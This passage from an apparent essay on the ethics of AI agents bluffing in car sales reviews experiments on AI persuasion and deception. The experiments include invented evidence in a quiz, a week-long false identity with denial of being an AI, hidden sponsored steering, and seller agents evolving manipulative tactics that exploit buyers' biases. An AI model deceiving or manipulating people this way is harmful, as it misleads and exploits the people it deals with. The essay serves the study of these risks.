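Some people would object to the bluff even if it cost the buyer only $50 and even if buyers in general discounted such claims well. They would say the agent took advantage of someone who couldn't fight back. Dees and Cramton's remark about bluffers who are "equally skilled" suggests this objection, since both sides of such a contest have the same chance of winning. Carson's view that it is wrong to exploit an unusually naive partner suggests it too.

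Unequal skill doesn't make a contest unfair by itself. A club player who challenges a grandmaster at chess and loses has no grounds for complaint. He might have grounds if the grandmaster had posed as a beginner and suggested playing for money, or if the club player needed to win to keep his flat. So average skill isn't enough to establish that an agent had an unfair advantage over a particular buyer. That depends on how her abilities compare with the agent's, whether she knew what she was facing, and whether she could have bought elsewhere or got help.

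One would also have to know that the agent gained because of the bluff. An AI agent selling a used car may get a better price because it has read every used-car listing in the country or because it doesn't get tired. The buyer may well resent these advantages, but a rule against bluffing would not remove them, so they are not reasons for such a rule.

The weaker party can also be an AI. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a framework for organisations whose AI agents deal with outside agents, describes a strategy in which one agent finds a flaw in the other and exploits it in bargaining. The strategy works best when one agent is more capable, because the stronger agent is better able to find and exploit the flaw. The framework identifies this as a risk but does not estimate how often it happens. If it does happen, a buyer whose agent is weaker than the dealer's has much the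 same complaint as a buyer with no agent, while a buyer whose agent is as good as the dealer's has no such complaint. Premise 3 distinguishes between people and AI. If the objection is to unfair advantage, the premise should instead distinguish between strong and weak bargainers, and the objection would then also apply to a gifted human negotiator who bluffs a beginner.

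## How well AI systems craft and sustain a false story

According to premise 3, AI agents persuade so much better than people that negotiators are no longer roughly equal. Two different skills could produce such a gap. Crafting a falsehood means wording it so that a listener believes it when she first hears it. Sustaining it means keeping it believable after she has asked questions and had time to think it over. A salesman may invent a convincing rival buyer but have no plausible answer when asked what that buyer does for a living.

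In the signal-jamming model, a seller who is better at sustaining a false story can exaggerate more easily, and one who is better at crafting it gets the buyer to rely more on the stated floor. Most of the buyer's error in that example came from that greater reliance, so the evidence about crafting matters more to the complaint about discounting.

### AI against champion debaters

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran four experiments with 6,923 listeners and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, listeners rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a person or an AI system that tried to persuade them, and then rated the proposal again. The chats lasted a median of 14 minutes, and the researchers didn't tell listeners which kind of partner they had. A baseline group chatted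 with an AI about something non-political. The table shows how many points each group of human persuaders moved listeners beyond that baseline, and how many more points AI moved them than those humans did.

| Human persuaders | Shift in listeners' ratings | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|
| 132 online workers chosen at random | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
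| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

All the debaters had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four had been world champions. They chose the topics, had three weeks' notice and competed for a top prize of £1,000.

On a hundred-point scale, AI's 4.6-point lead over the champion debaters was larger than the debaters' 3.6-point lead over randomly chosen online workers. Individuals within each group differed little, with an estimated standard deviation of about 0.7 points, and the best individual scored 4.0 points below AI. This is fairly direct evidence for Tarsney's "rough parity" among human beings, at least in text, and for the claim that AI falls outside it.

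Coaching didn't close the gap between the returning debaters and the AI that had beaten them. Over two four-hour sessions, they could practise against the AI, read its instructions and see what it would have written at any point in their own past conversations. They then wrote longer messages with about 50% more checkable claims, but their persuasiveness rose by 1.0 point, which could easily be due to chance.

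The debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds, while the AI's averaged 294 words and took less than a second. When the researchers held the AI to a similar length and pace, about 55 words and 92 seconds per reply, its lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to zero, give or take 1.7. Listeners rated the restricted AI's arguments as weaker and felt they had learned less from it, though it seemed more human to them.

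Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that the AI's advantage comes from the amount of information it gives. The AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation at full speed and about 12 when slowed. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in how far listeners moved, and the number of accurate claims accounted for 75 per cent. These are correlations between group averages, and the experiment limited speed and length together, so it can't separate their effects. Still, the results count against the idea that AI systems have found an especially persuasive way of phrasing things. The slowed AI showed no sign of the advantage a program might get from choosing the best of a thousand drafts, although it wasn't set up to do that.

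Slowing the AI reduced its persuasiveness to that of coached champion debaters, who changed listeners' views about twice as much as random online workers did. An AI seller that typed no faster than a human would therefore probably still out-persuade the ordinary car buyer or car salesman.

Being able to produce more facts helps less with a bluff than with a policy debate, because nobody can produce 37 facts about a floor that only the seller knows. An AI agent could add other claims, such as what the seller still owes on the car, what the new brakes cost and who else has called. Many of these would fall outside the permission to bluff if they were false, but true ones can still make a false floor more believable. For example, twenty genuine listings of similar cars above $21,000 would make that figure look reasonable, and an AI agent can find and present them in a second.

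### From opinions to money

The fourth experiment tested whether the lead extends from opinions to behaviour. Canvassers from a British fundraising firm competed with Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, to get people to donate some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The firm had raised more than £800,000 for the same charity in earlier years. Compared with people who had a neutral chat, those who talked to a canvasser gave 6.6 pence more and those who talked to Claude gave 21.3 pence more. The sums were tiny, and people may give away a bonus more easily than their savings, but the money was real.

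The effects mostly wore off. When the researchers contacted listeners again in September 2026, five to ten months after the policy conversations, AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The donation experiment had no detectable effect on a new donation about four and a half months later. This is an important limit on AI persuasion in political campaigns, but it would do little to protect a car buyer who signs the contract the same afternoon.

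All of this evidence concerns persuasion in general, and lying is a narrower skill. The researchers instructed the AI to inform listeners about the policies, and it could win them over without deceiving them. None of the human persuaders bargained or sold for a living, and Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that experienced negotiators and salespeople might do better.

The study's one finding about falsehoods concerns the listeners. Some of the persuaders' claims were inaccurate, and listeners afterwards rated whether their partner had "lied or made things up". Those ratings were almost unrelated to the share of claims that were inaccurate (a correlation of 0.05). Inaccurate claims were also about as strongly associated with persuasion as accurate ones. Listeners who can't tell true claims from false ones within a conversation will have trouble discounting the false ones, whoever makes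 them.

### Persuaders paid to mislead

Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) tested deception directly in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*. Of their 1,242 participants, 888 took a quiz of ten two-choice questions and 354 acted as persuaders. Some questions tested general knowledge, some paired a real answer with an invented one, and some asked for forecasts, such as whether it would rain in Phoenix on a certain day. Quiz takers earned a reward for correct answers, and persuaders earned one for getting the quiz taker to choose an assigned answer. That answer was picked at random, so it was wrong about half the time. Of the quiz takers, 354 chatted with a human persuader, 354 with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and 180 worked alone.

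Quiz takers went along with the wrong answer 45.7 per cent of the time when Claude was pushing it and 35.4 per cent of the time when a person was. Some of them would have been wrong anyway, so a comparison with people who worked alone is a better measure of the damage. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, and its last column is a simple average of the two before it.

| Quiz taker's partner | Partner pushed the right answer | Partner pushed the wrong answer | Average |
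|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 70.2 |
| Human | 78.0 | 62.4 | 70.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.4 | 55.1 | 68.8 |

Claude's deception lowered quiz takers' accuracy by 15.1 percentage points, compared with 7.8 for deception by people. By this measure, Claude was about twice as good at misleading them. Most quiz takers still answered correctly most of the time.

The transcripts show what the difference could look like. One question asked whether Luther was the first name of the man who began the German Reformation. Claude, assigned to argue that it was, claimed that Martin was a middle name. When the quiz taker asked which documents showed this, Claude invented a monastery register in Erfurt that listed him as "Brother Luther". When another quiz taker asked a human persuader whether the man was Luther Martin or Martin Luther, the persuader replied, "Luther Martin, Unrelated". But people can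 be inventive too. One human persuader insisted that Darwin had sailed on the Terrier, named after the boat builder's favourite breed of dog, and claimed to have read Darwin's letters to the captain.

These persuaders were ordinary online workers with a cash incentive, roughly comparable to the weakest group in the later persuasion study. Claude's result against them is weak evidence of how it would do against a car salesperson with twenty years' experience. Claude 3.5 Sonnet is also an old model, and its successors may well lie more convincingly.

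The follow-up used DeepSeek v3. On the types of question that both studies included, quiz takers went along with its wrong answers 34.7 per cent of the time, against 28.2 per cent for the human persuaders. DeepSeek had no detectable lead when arguing for right answers. This comparison is weaker than the first because the human persuaders came from the earlier study. Claude's lead was also larger in deception (10.3 points) than in honest persuasion (3.5), probably partly because most people already knew the right answers, which left an honest persuader less to add.

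*Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models* (Pfründer, Loconte and colleagues, 2026) reports a related experiment in which people and a language model rewrote short personal stories so that lie-detection software would misjudge them. The model was much better than people at making invented stories pass as true, but much worse at making true stories look invented. If it had understood what gives a liar away, it should have been good at both. The analysis suggests that it made the same sort of general changes in either case, and that these changes happen to make a text look truthful. Such changes may be enough for a seller who wants to pass off a false story.

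### What the warning did

The lies worked even though the quiz takers had some reason to be careful. Liu and colleagues had told them that their partner might be a person or an AI and that its input "may or may not be helpful", which is a bit like what a car buyer knows about a dealer.

On average, though, quiz takers with a human partner lost as much accuracy from the lies as they gained from the honest advice, so they did as well as people who worked alone. Those with Claude finished about a point and a half lower, which may be chance. Like the buyers who couldn't tell a restrained seller from one that exaggerated a lot, the quiz takers made errors that roughly cancelled out, but their accuracy on any one question depended on whether their partner was honest. Honesty made a difference of 15.6 points with a human partner and 27.3 points with Claude. The argument depends on evidence that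 AI makes this kind of variation worse than it already is among people, and this study provides some.

However, a quiz is a harder test for the listener than haggling. A quiz taker didn't know which way her partner was trying to steer her, and with only two answers to choose from, she could only believe or disbelieve him. A car buyer knows that the seller wants her to overestimate the lowest price he would accept, and she can assume the real figure is lower without deciding whether he is lying. So the experiment shows that people are bad at spotting an AI's lies, but not how well they would discount its exaggerations.

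People seem to resist persuasion better when they know the speaker's aim. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports that disclosing a chatbot's intent to persuade reduced how much it persuaded people. Almost all the participants already knew that they were talking to an AI, including 98 per cent of those who saw no label, so the disclosure mainly informed them of the chatbot's purpose. A customer who opens a chat window on a car dealer's website probably knows that the chatbot is there to sell her a car, but she may need to be told that it will lie about the price.

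### Why people find lying hard

A human liar has to invent a story, remember it and keep it consistent while watching the listener for signs of doubt. A seller who tells a buyer that a nurse has offered $22,000 in cash must remember not to call her a teacher later. He may also be nervous. *Mining Bodily Cues to Deception* describes three processes that can affect how liars behave: emotion, extra mental effort and the attempt to look natural. These processes can have opposite effects, and studies have found both more and less leg movement in liars.

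That may be why lying has so few reliable signs. *Markers of Deception in Italian Speech* summarises a review of 116 studies and 158 possible cues, which found that liars are on the whole tenser and less forthcoming. A later review of nine features of speech found that only a higher-pitched voice and a longer pause before answering were reliably linked to lying, and both effects were small.

People are only slightly better than chance at detecting lies. *Accuracy of deception judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined results from 206 documents and 24,483 people who tried to tell lies from truths without training or special aids. They were right 54 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing, and recognised 61 per cent of true statements but only 47 per cent of lies. Experience doesn't seem to help much, since *The effect of statement type and repetition on deception detection*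 reports that police officers, judges and psychiatrists do no better than novices. One reason is that people tend to presume honesty until something makes them suspicious, as *In their own words*, an article about fraud victims, explains. This tendency is probably weaker in price negotiations, such as those with a car dealer.

An AI agent that communicates by text doesn't reveal nerves through a rising voice or fidgeting, and it can answer an awkward question at once. If people detect lies only slightly better than chance, though, hiding every sign of nerves can't help a liar much. Much of the benefit also comes from using text, since a human dealer who types into a chat window hides his face and voice too, and has time to look up what he said an hour ago.

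Appearing competent may help an AI agent sustain a false story. Hartwig and Bond (2011), in *Why do lie-catchers fail?*, found that people strongly associate seeming incompetent with deception (a correlation of 0.59). Language models produce fluent, well-organised and detailed answers by default, so someone who judges honesty by apparent competence will tend to trust an AI agent whether or not it is telling the truth.

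An AI agent's biggest advantage in lying could be its ability to keep a story straight. It can check each new sentence against a full record of the conversation, and it doesn't get flustered. The experiments on lie detection provide little evidence about this, because participants mostly make quick judgments. A lie that has to last a week is more likely to be exposed by a contradiction or an inconvenient fact than by a tremor in the voice.

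### A false identity for a week

In the longest test, an AI system maintained a false identity for seven days. Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) studied scams in which criminals befriend people online before taking their money in *Love, Lies, and Language Models*. The researchers told 22 volunteers that they would text with two people. One partner was actually an AI system built mainly on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with a made-up job, family and past, and instructions to deny being an AI. The other was a person with six hours of training. On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. The volunteers trusted the AI more, and 46 per cent complied with its request, compared with 18 per cent for the human partners.

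The AI once forgot a volunteer's name and once introduced itself twice, but the volunteers accepted excuses such as being forgetful that day. Several had moments of doubt, but nearly all talked themselves out of it. One asked outright whether the partner was using AI and believed the partner's reply that he was typing between work projects.

With 22 volunteers, those percentages represent ten people against four. The human partners did this as part of their jobs, while the AI was always attentive and received 70 to 80 per cent of the volunteers' messages. Volunteers may have installed the app because they liked that partner more. Liking someone is also different from believing a particular claim under hostile questioning, and nobody in the study had a reason to be hostile. Once the researchers revealed that one partner was an AI, 20 of the 22 volunteers could identify it. The researchers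 attributed this to hindsight. It also suggests that the volunteers had noticed clues but had no reason to act on them. Someone haggling with a dealer's AI agent usually would have a reason.

The AI also needed a good deal of help from software the researchers wrote, which summarised each day's conversation and made the replies look human by adding typing errors and delays. An ordinary chatbot on a dealer's website might not be able to do the same.

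### People who know that an AI may be lying

People are poor at spotting an AI's lie even when they are looking for it. In *RogueAI* (Candussio, Ballarin and colleagues, 2026), visitors to an Italian science festival questioned two AI agents about a fictional crime, knowing that one of them had permission to lie. They could ask each agent up to four questions before deciding which one that was. They were right in 56.6 per cent of 415 games, and those who used all eight questions did no better. Players who accused an agent directly were right 50.6 per cent of the time, compared with 60.2 per cent for those who didn't, perhaps because they had already made up their minds or because the accusation gave the agent a chance to deny it convincingly.

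The lying agent did answer differently from the honest one. It hedged more, wrote slightly shorter answers and asked a question back three times as often. A simple statistical model that used only such features of style identified the liar 75.6 per cent of the time. The players lost partly because they concentrated on alibis and facts rather than on how the agents answered. They might learn to notice these signs, and software could look for them too. But the signs come from GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, playing one particular game, and a newer model may show different ones or fewer.

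That game had no human liar, so it can't show whether AI lies are harder to catch. Kao, Vats and Davis (2026) made that comparison in *Hidden in Plain Text* using the party game Mafia, in which two secret killers try to pass as innocent townspeople for several rounds. They collected 35 games played by AI agents and 28 played by people, and had another AI model read the transcripts and name the killers. It named at least one correctly in 52 per cent of its readings of the AI games and 59 per cent of its readings of the human games. The AI killers had their biggest advantage on the first day. In games that lasted four days, they were easier to find than the human killers (78 per cent against 62.5). Only nine AI games and eight human games lasted that long, so the reversal could be chance, and a model's judgment may differ from a person's. Still, the reversal doesn't support the idea that AI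 is especially good at keeping a deception going.

### Influence that fades

The quiz experiment also points that way. On the first question, quiz takers went along with Claude about 13 points more often than with the human persuaders. Claude's influence then fell by about one point per question, and most of its lead was gone by the tenth. DeepSeek started about 7 points ahead of the human persuaders and lost influence at a similar rate. The human persuaders' influence stayed the same throughout.

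The decline came mainly from the lies. Claude's success with wrong answers fell by about 1.6 points per question, while its success with right answers didn't fall significantly. Liu and colleagues also found that after a quiz taker had stayed at least 80 per cent confident of the right answer while Claude argued for the wrong one, quiz takers went along with Claude 60.5 per cent of the time instead of 72.6, which put it level with the human persuaders. The same experience with a human persuader made no difference. The analysis was exploratory, and people who are that sure of themselves may be harder to persuade in any case, though that should have shown up with human persuaders as well.

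Style may explain why people forgave human persuaders but not Claude. Claude wrote about 70 words per question to the humans' 14, hedged less and used more words like "absolutely". A persuader who sounds certain and turns out to be wrong looks like a liar or a fool, but people can dismiss a casual message like "new Zealand sounds better" as a mistake. The later study of persuasion found no sign that emphatic words explained AI's lead, so they may reduce trust more than they build it. The AI label seems a weaker explanation. Some 91 per cent of Claude's partners correctly thought they were talking to an AI, but about half of the people talking to a human thought so too, and those who did were no less compliant than the rest.

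This may not protect a car buyer much. The quiz takers became wary because they sometimes knew the answer, but a buyer almost never finds out what the seller would have accepted, even after the sale. She might catch a false claim about the brakes or a rival buyer, which would give her good reason to doubt the seller's stated minimum price too. She also buys only one car, so she is more like a quiz taker on the first question than on the tenth. Claude's honest advice also kept its influence in the quiz, so a dealer could have an AI agent tell the truth about everything the buyer can check and lie only about the minimum price.

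## Fitting a deception to one person's biases

An AI agent that tells a car buyer the truth about everything she can check may still get her to overpay by exploiting a cognitive bias (a systematic error in judgment). Human salespeople have long done this. An AI agent could do it better if it can work out from a buyer's messages how much she can pay, how badly she needs the car and what kind of pressure she is likely to give in to.

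### Four tactics and whether they involve a falsehood

The simplest tactic is to name a high number first. The seller, whose floor is $20,000, asks for $27,000. The buyer doesn't believe the car is worth that, but she starts from $27,000 and works down to a price that seems plausible, often stopping too soon. The high price may also make her think of reasons for it, such as the low mileage. This effect is called anchoring, and even an absurd number can produce it. Orr and Guthrie, in *Anchoring, Information, Expertise, and Negotiation*, suggest that merely asking people whether the average temperature in San Francisco is above or below 558 degrees would influence their estimates. *Winning a battle but losing the war* points out that anchoring can also affect estimates of an opponent's reservation price. A high asking price can therefore mislead the buyer about the seller's floor just as a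 bluff does, even though the seller has said nothing false.

A false deadline usually requires a false statement. The seller says, "This price is only good until six tonight," and the buyer doesn't spend the evening looking at other cars. If the seller would take the same price tomorrow, this is a bluff about its resolve. The permission to bluff doesn't cover a false claim that the manufacturer's rebate ends tonight, because that is a lie about a checkable fact. A seller who really withdraws the offer at six puts the same pressure on her without lying.

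Loss framing depends on the choice of words. Suppose the seller has come down from $24,500 to $23,000. It could tell the buyer that it has taken $1,500 off, or that she will lose $1,500 if she leaves without buying. People generally mind a loss more than they enjoy a gain of the same size, so the second wording puts more pressure on her. Both statements are true if the discount ends when she leaves.

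In a feigned concession, the seller gives up something it never wanted and asks for something in return. For example, a seller that wants to hand over the car on Monday learns that the buyer wants Monday too. It says it would prefer Friday, hesitates, then agrees to Monday and asks for another $300. Petrowsky, Boecker and colleagues call this kind of pretence an "illusory conflict" in *The power and peril of first offers in negotiations* (2025). It works partly because people feel they should return a favour. "I'd prefer Friday" is false, but the seller could get much the same result without a false statement by asking the buyer what a Monday handover is worth to her. She would still end up with a false belief about what the seller wants, so this is also deception.

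### How far a first offer moves the price

Orr and Guthrie pooled the early experiments in 2005 and found a correlation of about 0.50 between the anchor, usually the first offer, and the final price. Petrowsky and colleagues analysed a much larger set, 90 studies with 16,334 participants, and found a correlation of 0.62 between the size of the first offer and the value of the agreement. At that strength, differences in first offers account for about 38 per cent of the variation in outcomes.

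Some of this may not be bias. A buyer can reasonably learn something about the car from the asking price, and sellers who open high may hold out longest. But ambitious first offers led to terms 1.14 standard deviations better than moderate ones did, a large effect by the standards of psychology.

Ambitious offers also led to fewer deals and left the people who received them less satisfied. In two new experiments with 2,121 participants, Petrowsky and colleagues found that anger explained the failed deals. First offers had smaller effects when the parties had to settle other issues besides price.

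Anyone can ask for $27,000, so a high anchor needs little persuasive skill. It is harder to know how high a seller can go before this particular buyer gets angry and leaves. The seller might also open below what the buyer would have paid. Better information about the buyer would help with both problems.

### What AI agents do with these tactics

Several experiments suggest that language models use such tactics clumsily unless trained to bargain. In *LLM Rationalis?* (2025), GPT-4.1-nano, a small OpenAI model, most often anchored and then conceded gradually, doing so 50 per cent of the time, compared with 18 per cent for human negotiators. But several of the small models often revealed their reservation prices early when selling, despite instructions not to.

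Knowing what the buyer wants doesn't necessarily help the seller either. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) had AI agents sell cars to one another, bargaining over ten terms such as price, colour and warranty. In some trials, the seller received a ranked list of the buyer's priorities. It understood the list well but mostly used it to accommodate the buyer. With the list, the seller's average score fell from 0.45 to 0.40 and the buyer's rose from 0.65 to 0.72, on a scale where 0 is the walk-away point and 1 is the ideal deal.

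The final price in those negotiations depended strongly on the first price either side named, and only weakly on how much each side cared about price. The AI agents therefore seem to be susceptible to anchoring too. A buyer who knows this can open with a very low offer, which weakens the complaint that an AI seller unfairly exploits a weakness the buyer can't exploit in return.

Sellers also did poorly when they had to guess the buyer's hidden traits. Lei (2026), in *PrefBench*, ran 7,500 simulated negotiations over customised vehicles. The language models closed more than 99 per cent of their deals, but even the best made only slightly more profit than a seller that priced at random.

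Training for profit seems to change this. *EvoEmo* (2025) describes seller agents that were selected for the best payoff and evolved manipulative tactics aimed at buyers' biases, because those tactics raised the price and nothing in the payoff penalised them. *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (2026) describes a trained seller that quoted its list price of $34.99 to three simulated buyers. Two of them stuck at their opening bids, so the seller concentrated on the third, who raised its bid from $10.45 to $18.00 and then to $32.50, which the seller accepted. The seller couldn't see the buyers' budgets, but this buyer had the largest, $38.37.

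All of these buyers were simulated, and most of the models are well behind the best of late 2026. A test with 10,101 real people suggests that cruder forms of pressure may not work very well. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, had Google's Gemini 3 Pro try to change people's minds about public policy, investments or food supplements. In the policy conversations, manipulative cues such as guilt, fear and false urgency appeared in 30.3 per cent of the model's replies when its instructions called for them, and in 8.8 per cent when it had only a hidden goal and instructions not to deceive. Yet the model usually wasn't more successful when it manipulated more, and people whose conversations contained appeals to fear or guilt were less likely to be persuaded.

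### Reading the buyer

Tailoring means using information about a particular person to choose what to say to them. Suppose one buyer writes, "My car died on Thursday and I start a new job on Monday. I've never done this before and I'm scared of getting it wrong." An AI agent could infer that she is in a hurry, inexperienced and anxious, and so give her a deadline and warn her about what she stands to lose. Another buyer writes that he has three quotes and wants a final figure by email. A deadline would probably annoy him, so the agent might pretend to make a concession instead.

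A buyer's way of shopping can also reveal her budget. *When Agents Shop for You* (Alavi and Nozari, 2026) describes an experiment in which AI agents shopped for headphones on behalf of fictional consumers. Each agent received a description of its consumer, such as a consultant who flies a lot, but no budget. Another model then read the conversations and estimated the most each consumer would pay. Over a range from $50 to $500, its estimates rose by about a dollar for each extra dollar the consumer would actually pay, and they were off by $48 on average. Removing all mention of the consumers' jobs, lifestyles and possessions from the conversations made little difference.

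Real people's budgets would be harder to estimate. The researchers wrote each profile to suggest a certain budget, and the model that made the estimates may have relied on the same stereotypes as the shopping agents about what consultants and graduate students spend. A real consultant might have a small budget because they are saving for a house. The result shows that a shopper's questions about features and reactions to prices can reveal something about their budget, but it may greatly overstate how much they reveal when the shopper is a real person.

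### Whether tailoring makes AI more persuasive

*On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) provides the best-known evidence in favour. In its short online debates, people faced either another person or GPT-4, and some of these opponents had demographic information about them. When GPT-4 had this information, it was more persuasive than human opponents in 64.4 per cent of the debates where the two were not equally persuasive. It raised by 81.2 per cent the odds that people would agree more with their opponent after the debate.

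That comparison combines the effect of tailoring with GPT-4's general lead over people. Isolating the effect of tailoring requires comparing GPT-4 with and without the personal information. The article originally reported a statistically significant difference between the two, but Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) found a calculation error, described in an *Author Correction*. The corrected estimate is that the information raised the odds by 48.7 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −2.9 to +127.6, so the study is compatible with both a large benefit from tailoring and no benefit.

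*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), a much larger study, found that personalisation had a small effect. Language models discussed political issues with 76,977 people in Britain. The study tested three ways of personalising the conversations, using people's initial opinions, their explanations of those opinions and, in some cases, nine facts such as age and party. Personalisation added an average of 0.43 points to a shift of 8.5 points, or about 5 per cent, and no method added more than one point.

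Studies of tailored written messages have had mixed results. *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* found GPT-4's tailored messages persuasive, but no more so than its generic ones. Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026), in *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, found that tailored GPT-4 texts moved their 164 readers no further than a neutral text moved another 156 people. They didn't test untailored GPT-4 texts, so the result is weak evidence about tailoring itself. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026), tailored appeals raised more in donations than generic ones in one study but not in another. Appeals tailored to the wrong sort of person did worse than generic ones in both studies, so an agent that misreads a buyer may do worse with a tailored message than with a generic one.

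Together, these findings are fairly strong evidence that knowing someone's age, politics and opinions adds little to AI's ability to change their political views. They are weaker evidence about haggling, because a tailored political message still has to change someone's mind, whereas a seller who has worked out that the buyer can pay $24,000 can hold out for a price close to that without bluffing.

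Experiments on opinions and donations also can't show whether tailored exaggeration misleads buyers even when they discount a seller's claims. It might if an agent exaggerated far more to buyers who seemed badly informed.

### A shopping adviser that works for the seller

AI had a much larger effect in a shopping experiment reported in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026). The researchers asked 2,012 regular e-book readers to choose a book from a catalogue of 5,495 real titles, having secretly picked a random fifth of the titles as "sponsored". Some people used an ordinary search page and others chatted with one of five AI models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. Afterwards, the researchers asked people whether they had noticed any steering and, if so, towards which books. The last column of the table gives the share of the named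 books that were sponsored, counting anyone who had noticed nothing as zero.

| How people shopped | Chose a sponsored book (%) | Detection accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Search page with sponsored books near the top | 22.4 | 2.9 |
| Chat with sponsored books first, described neutrally | 26.8 | 3.6 |
| Chat with an AI told to promote sponsored books | 61.2 | 17.9 |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5 | 35.1 |
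| Chat with an AI told to promote them and hide it | 40.7 | 9.5 |

The share of people who chose a sponsored book was nearly three times as high with an AI instructed to persuade them as with the search page. Warning people and labelling the books lowered that share by 5.7 percentage points, but the drop could be due to chance. When the AI was also told to hide its intent, it persuaded fewer people, but people were much less likely to notice that intent.

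The models described sponsored books at greater length and in warmer terms, and linked them to what the person had said about their tastes. They gave the other books flat descriptions or added caveats. Outright false claims were rare and only 3 percentage points more common for sponsored books than for the others, but embellishment was 43 points more common. People chose a sponsored book most often when the AI hedged about the other books or undersold them, and next most often when it personalised its descriptions. The researchers didn't vary these tactics independently, so this order may not reflect which ones caused the choices.

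The researchers offered people a dollar in exchange for the book they had chosen, and more than 60 per cent took it, so most of them can't have cared much which book they had. People the AI had persuaded were no more willing to give up their book than the others. When the researchers revealed which books were sponsored, about 5 per cent more of the people in the persuasion groups switched to the dollar.

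A more basic difference from haggling is that the AI posed as an adviser. People asked it to help them find a book they would like, but it was working for someone else. Buyers don't place that kind of trust in an AI agent that openly represents a car dealer, and they have good reason to discount its praise. The result is therefore poor evidence about declared opponents, but better evidence about a dealer's chatbot that first offers to help a customer find the right car and then negotiates the price. By then, she may have told it her budget and deadline because she thought it was helping her.

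### Whether exploiting a bias is a different wrong

Unlike a bluff, which gives the buyer a false premise but may leave her reasoning sound, a tactic that exploits a bias makes her reason badly, perhaps from true premises. A buyer who knows that sellers ask too much can still be anchored by a high opening price if she adjusts too little from it. This weakens the common defence of bluffing that listeners discount what they hear.

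A negotiator can commit both wrongs in one sentence. To discount "I can't go below $21,000," the buyer starts from $21,000 and subtracts something, and people tend to make such adjustments too small. If so, buyers under-correct for human bluffs as well as AI ones, even when the two sides are equally skilled. This would weaken both the claim that rough parity keeps bluffing among people harmless and the case for singling out AI.

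Cohen (2023) argues in *Are All Deceptions Manipulative or All Manipulations Deceptive?* that deception and manipulation only partly overlap. In one of his examples, a grumpy man falsely says "No clue!" when a passer-by asks for directions. He deceives the passer-by but doesn't manipulate him, because manipulation typically involves attending to a particular person and playing on how his mind works. A seller who falsely tells every customer that $21,000 is the lowest price he can accept is rather like the grumpy man. If an AI agent says the same thing to one buyer because her messages suggest that she panics when she might lose a deal, it is manipulating her as well as deceiving her. On this view, tailoring can turn an ordinary bluff into something the permission to bluff was never meant to cover.

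### What the buyer would endorse on reflection

Tarsney defines AI deception and manipulation by a statement's effect on a person, regardless of what the system intends or whether it has intentions. His standard is what she would believe or choose in "semi-ideal" conditions, where she has seen all the available relevant information and had enough time to think about it. A statement is deceptive if it tends to move her beliefs further from those she would endorse in these conditions, and manipulative if it tends to do the same to her choices. Both definitions are broader than the ones used so far, since a statement can be deceptive without causing a false belief, and manipulative without exploiting any weakness in her reasoning.

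The standard is the buyer's own informed judgment, so nobody else has to decide what a good price or a rational choice would be. Tarsney assumes that in semi-ideal conditions she has the available information and enough time, but not that she reasons well. "Available" means available to humanity as a whole, for example on the public internet.

That makes the $21,000 bluff harder to judge, because the seller's real floor isn't public. Suppose the buyer would put the floor at $20,000 after reading price guides and thinking it over. A bluff that raises her estimate from $20,100 to $20,500 is then deceptive. But if similar cars were selling for enough that her informed estimate would be $21,000, the same false claim would bring her closer to it and pass the test. Even an honest seller could fail the test if its floor really were $21,000 because of an unusual debt on the car, since saying so would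 move her away from the $20,000 that the public information supports.

One could avoid this by revealing the lowest price the seller's agent may accept, which would often happen if AI agents had to disclose their prompts, as Tarsney proposes. But a buyer who knew that price would have no reason to offer more. Even Sherwood, who thinks all lies about price are wrong, lets negotiators keep their limits secret. Tarsney's test therefore works better for public facts than for secrets that a negotiator is entitled to keep.

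The test works better for anchors. Suppose similar cars sell for about $22,000, and a buyer would have opened with an offer of $21,000 and would stand by it after a day with the listings. If the seller's asking price of $27,000 leads her to offer $23,500 instead, the test counts this as manipulation, although the seller said nothing false. A moderate asking price passes if it brings a buyer with unrealistic hopes closer to what she would offer on reflection. The test can therefore identify misleading truths that a ban on lying would miss, but it would miss an anchor that still influences the buyer after a day of careful thought. It would also count a great many ordinary opening prices as manipulative, which may be why Tarsney prefers adding context to banning such statements. For example, a separate AI system could show the buyer what similar cars had sold for.

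A false deadline removes time to think, one of the two things the test requires. Under the test, the deadline manipulated the buyer if she would have wanted to see two other cars first, but not if a day's thought would have led her to the same car at the same price, even though the seller lied in both cases. The test is also hard to use for telling false deadlines from real ones, because usually only the seller knows whether it would wait until tomorrow, just as only the seller knows the lowest price it would accept.

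### Manipulation as hidden influence

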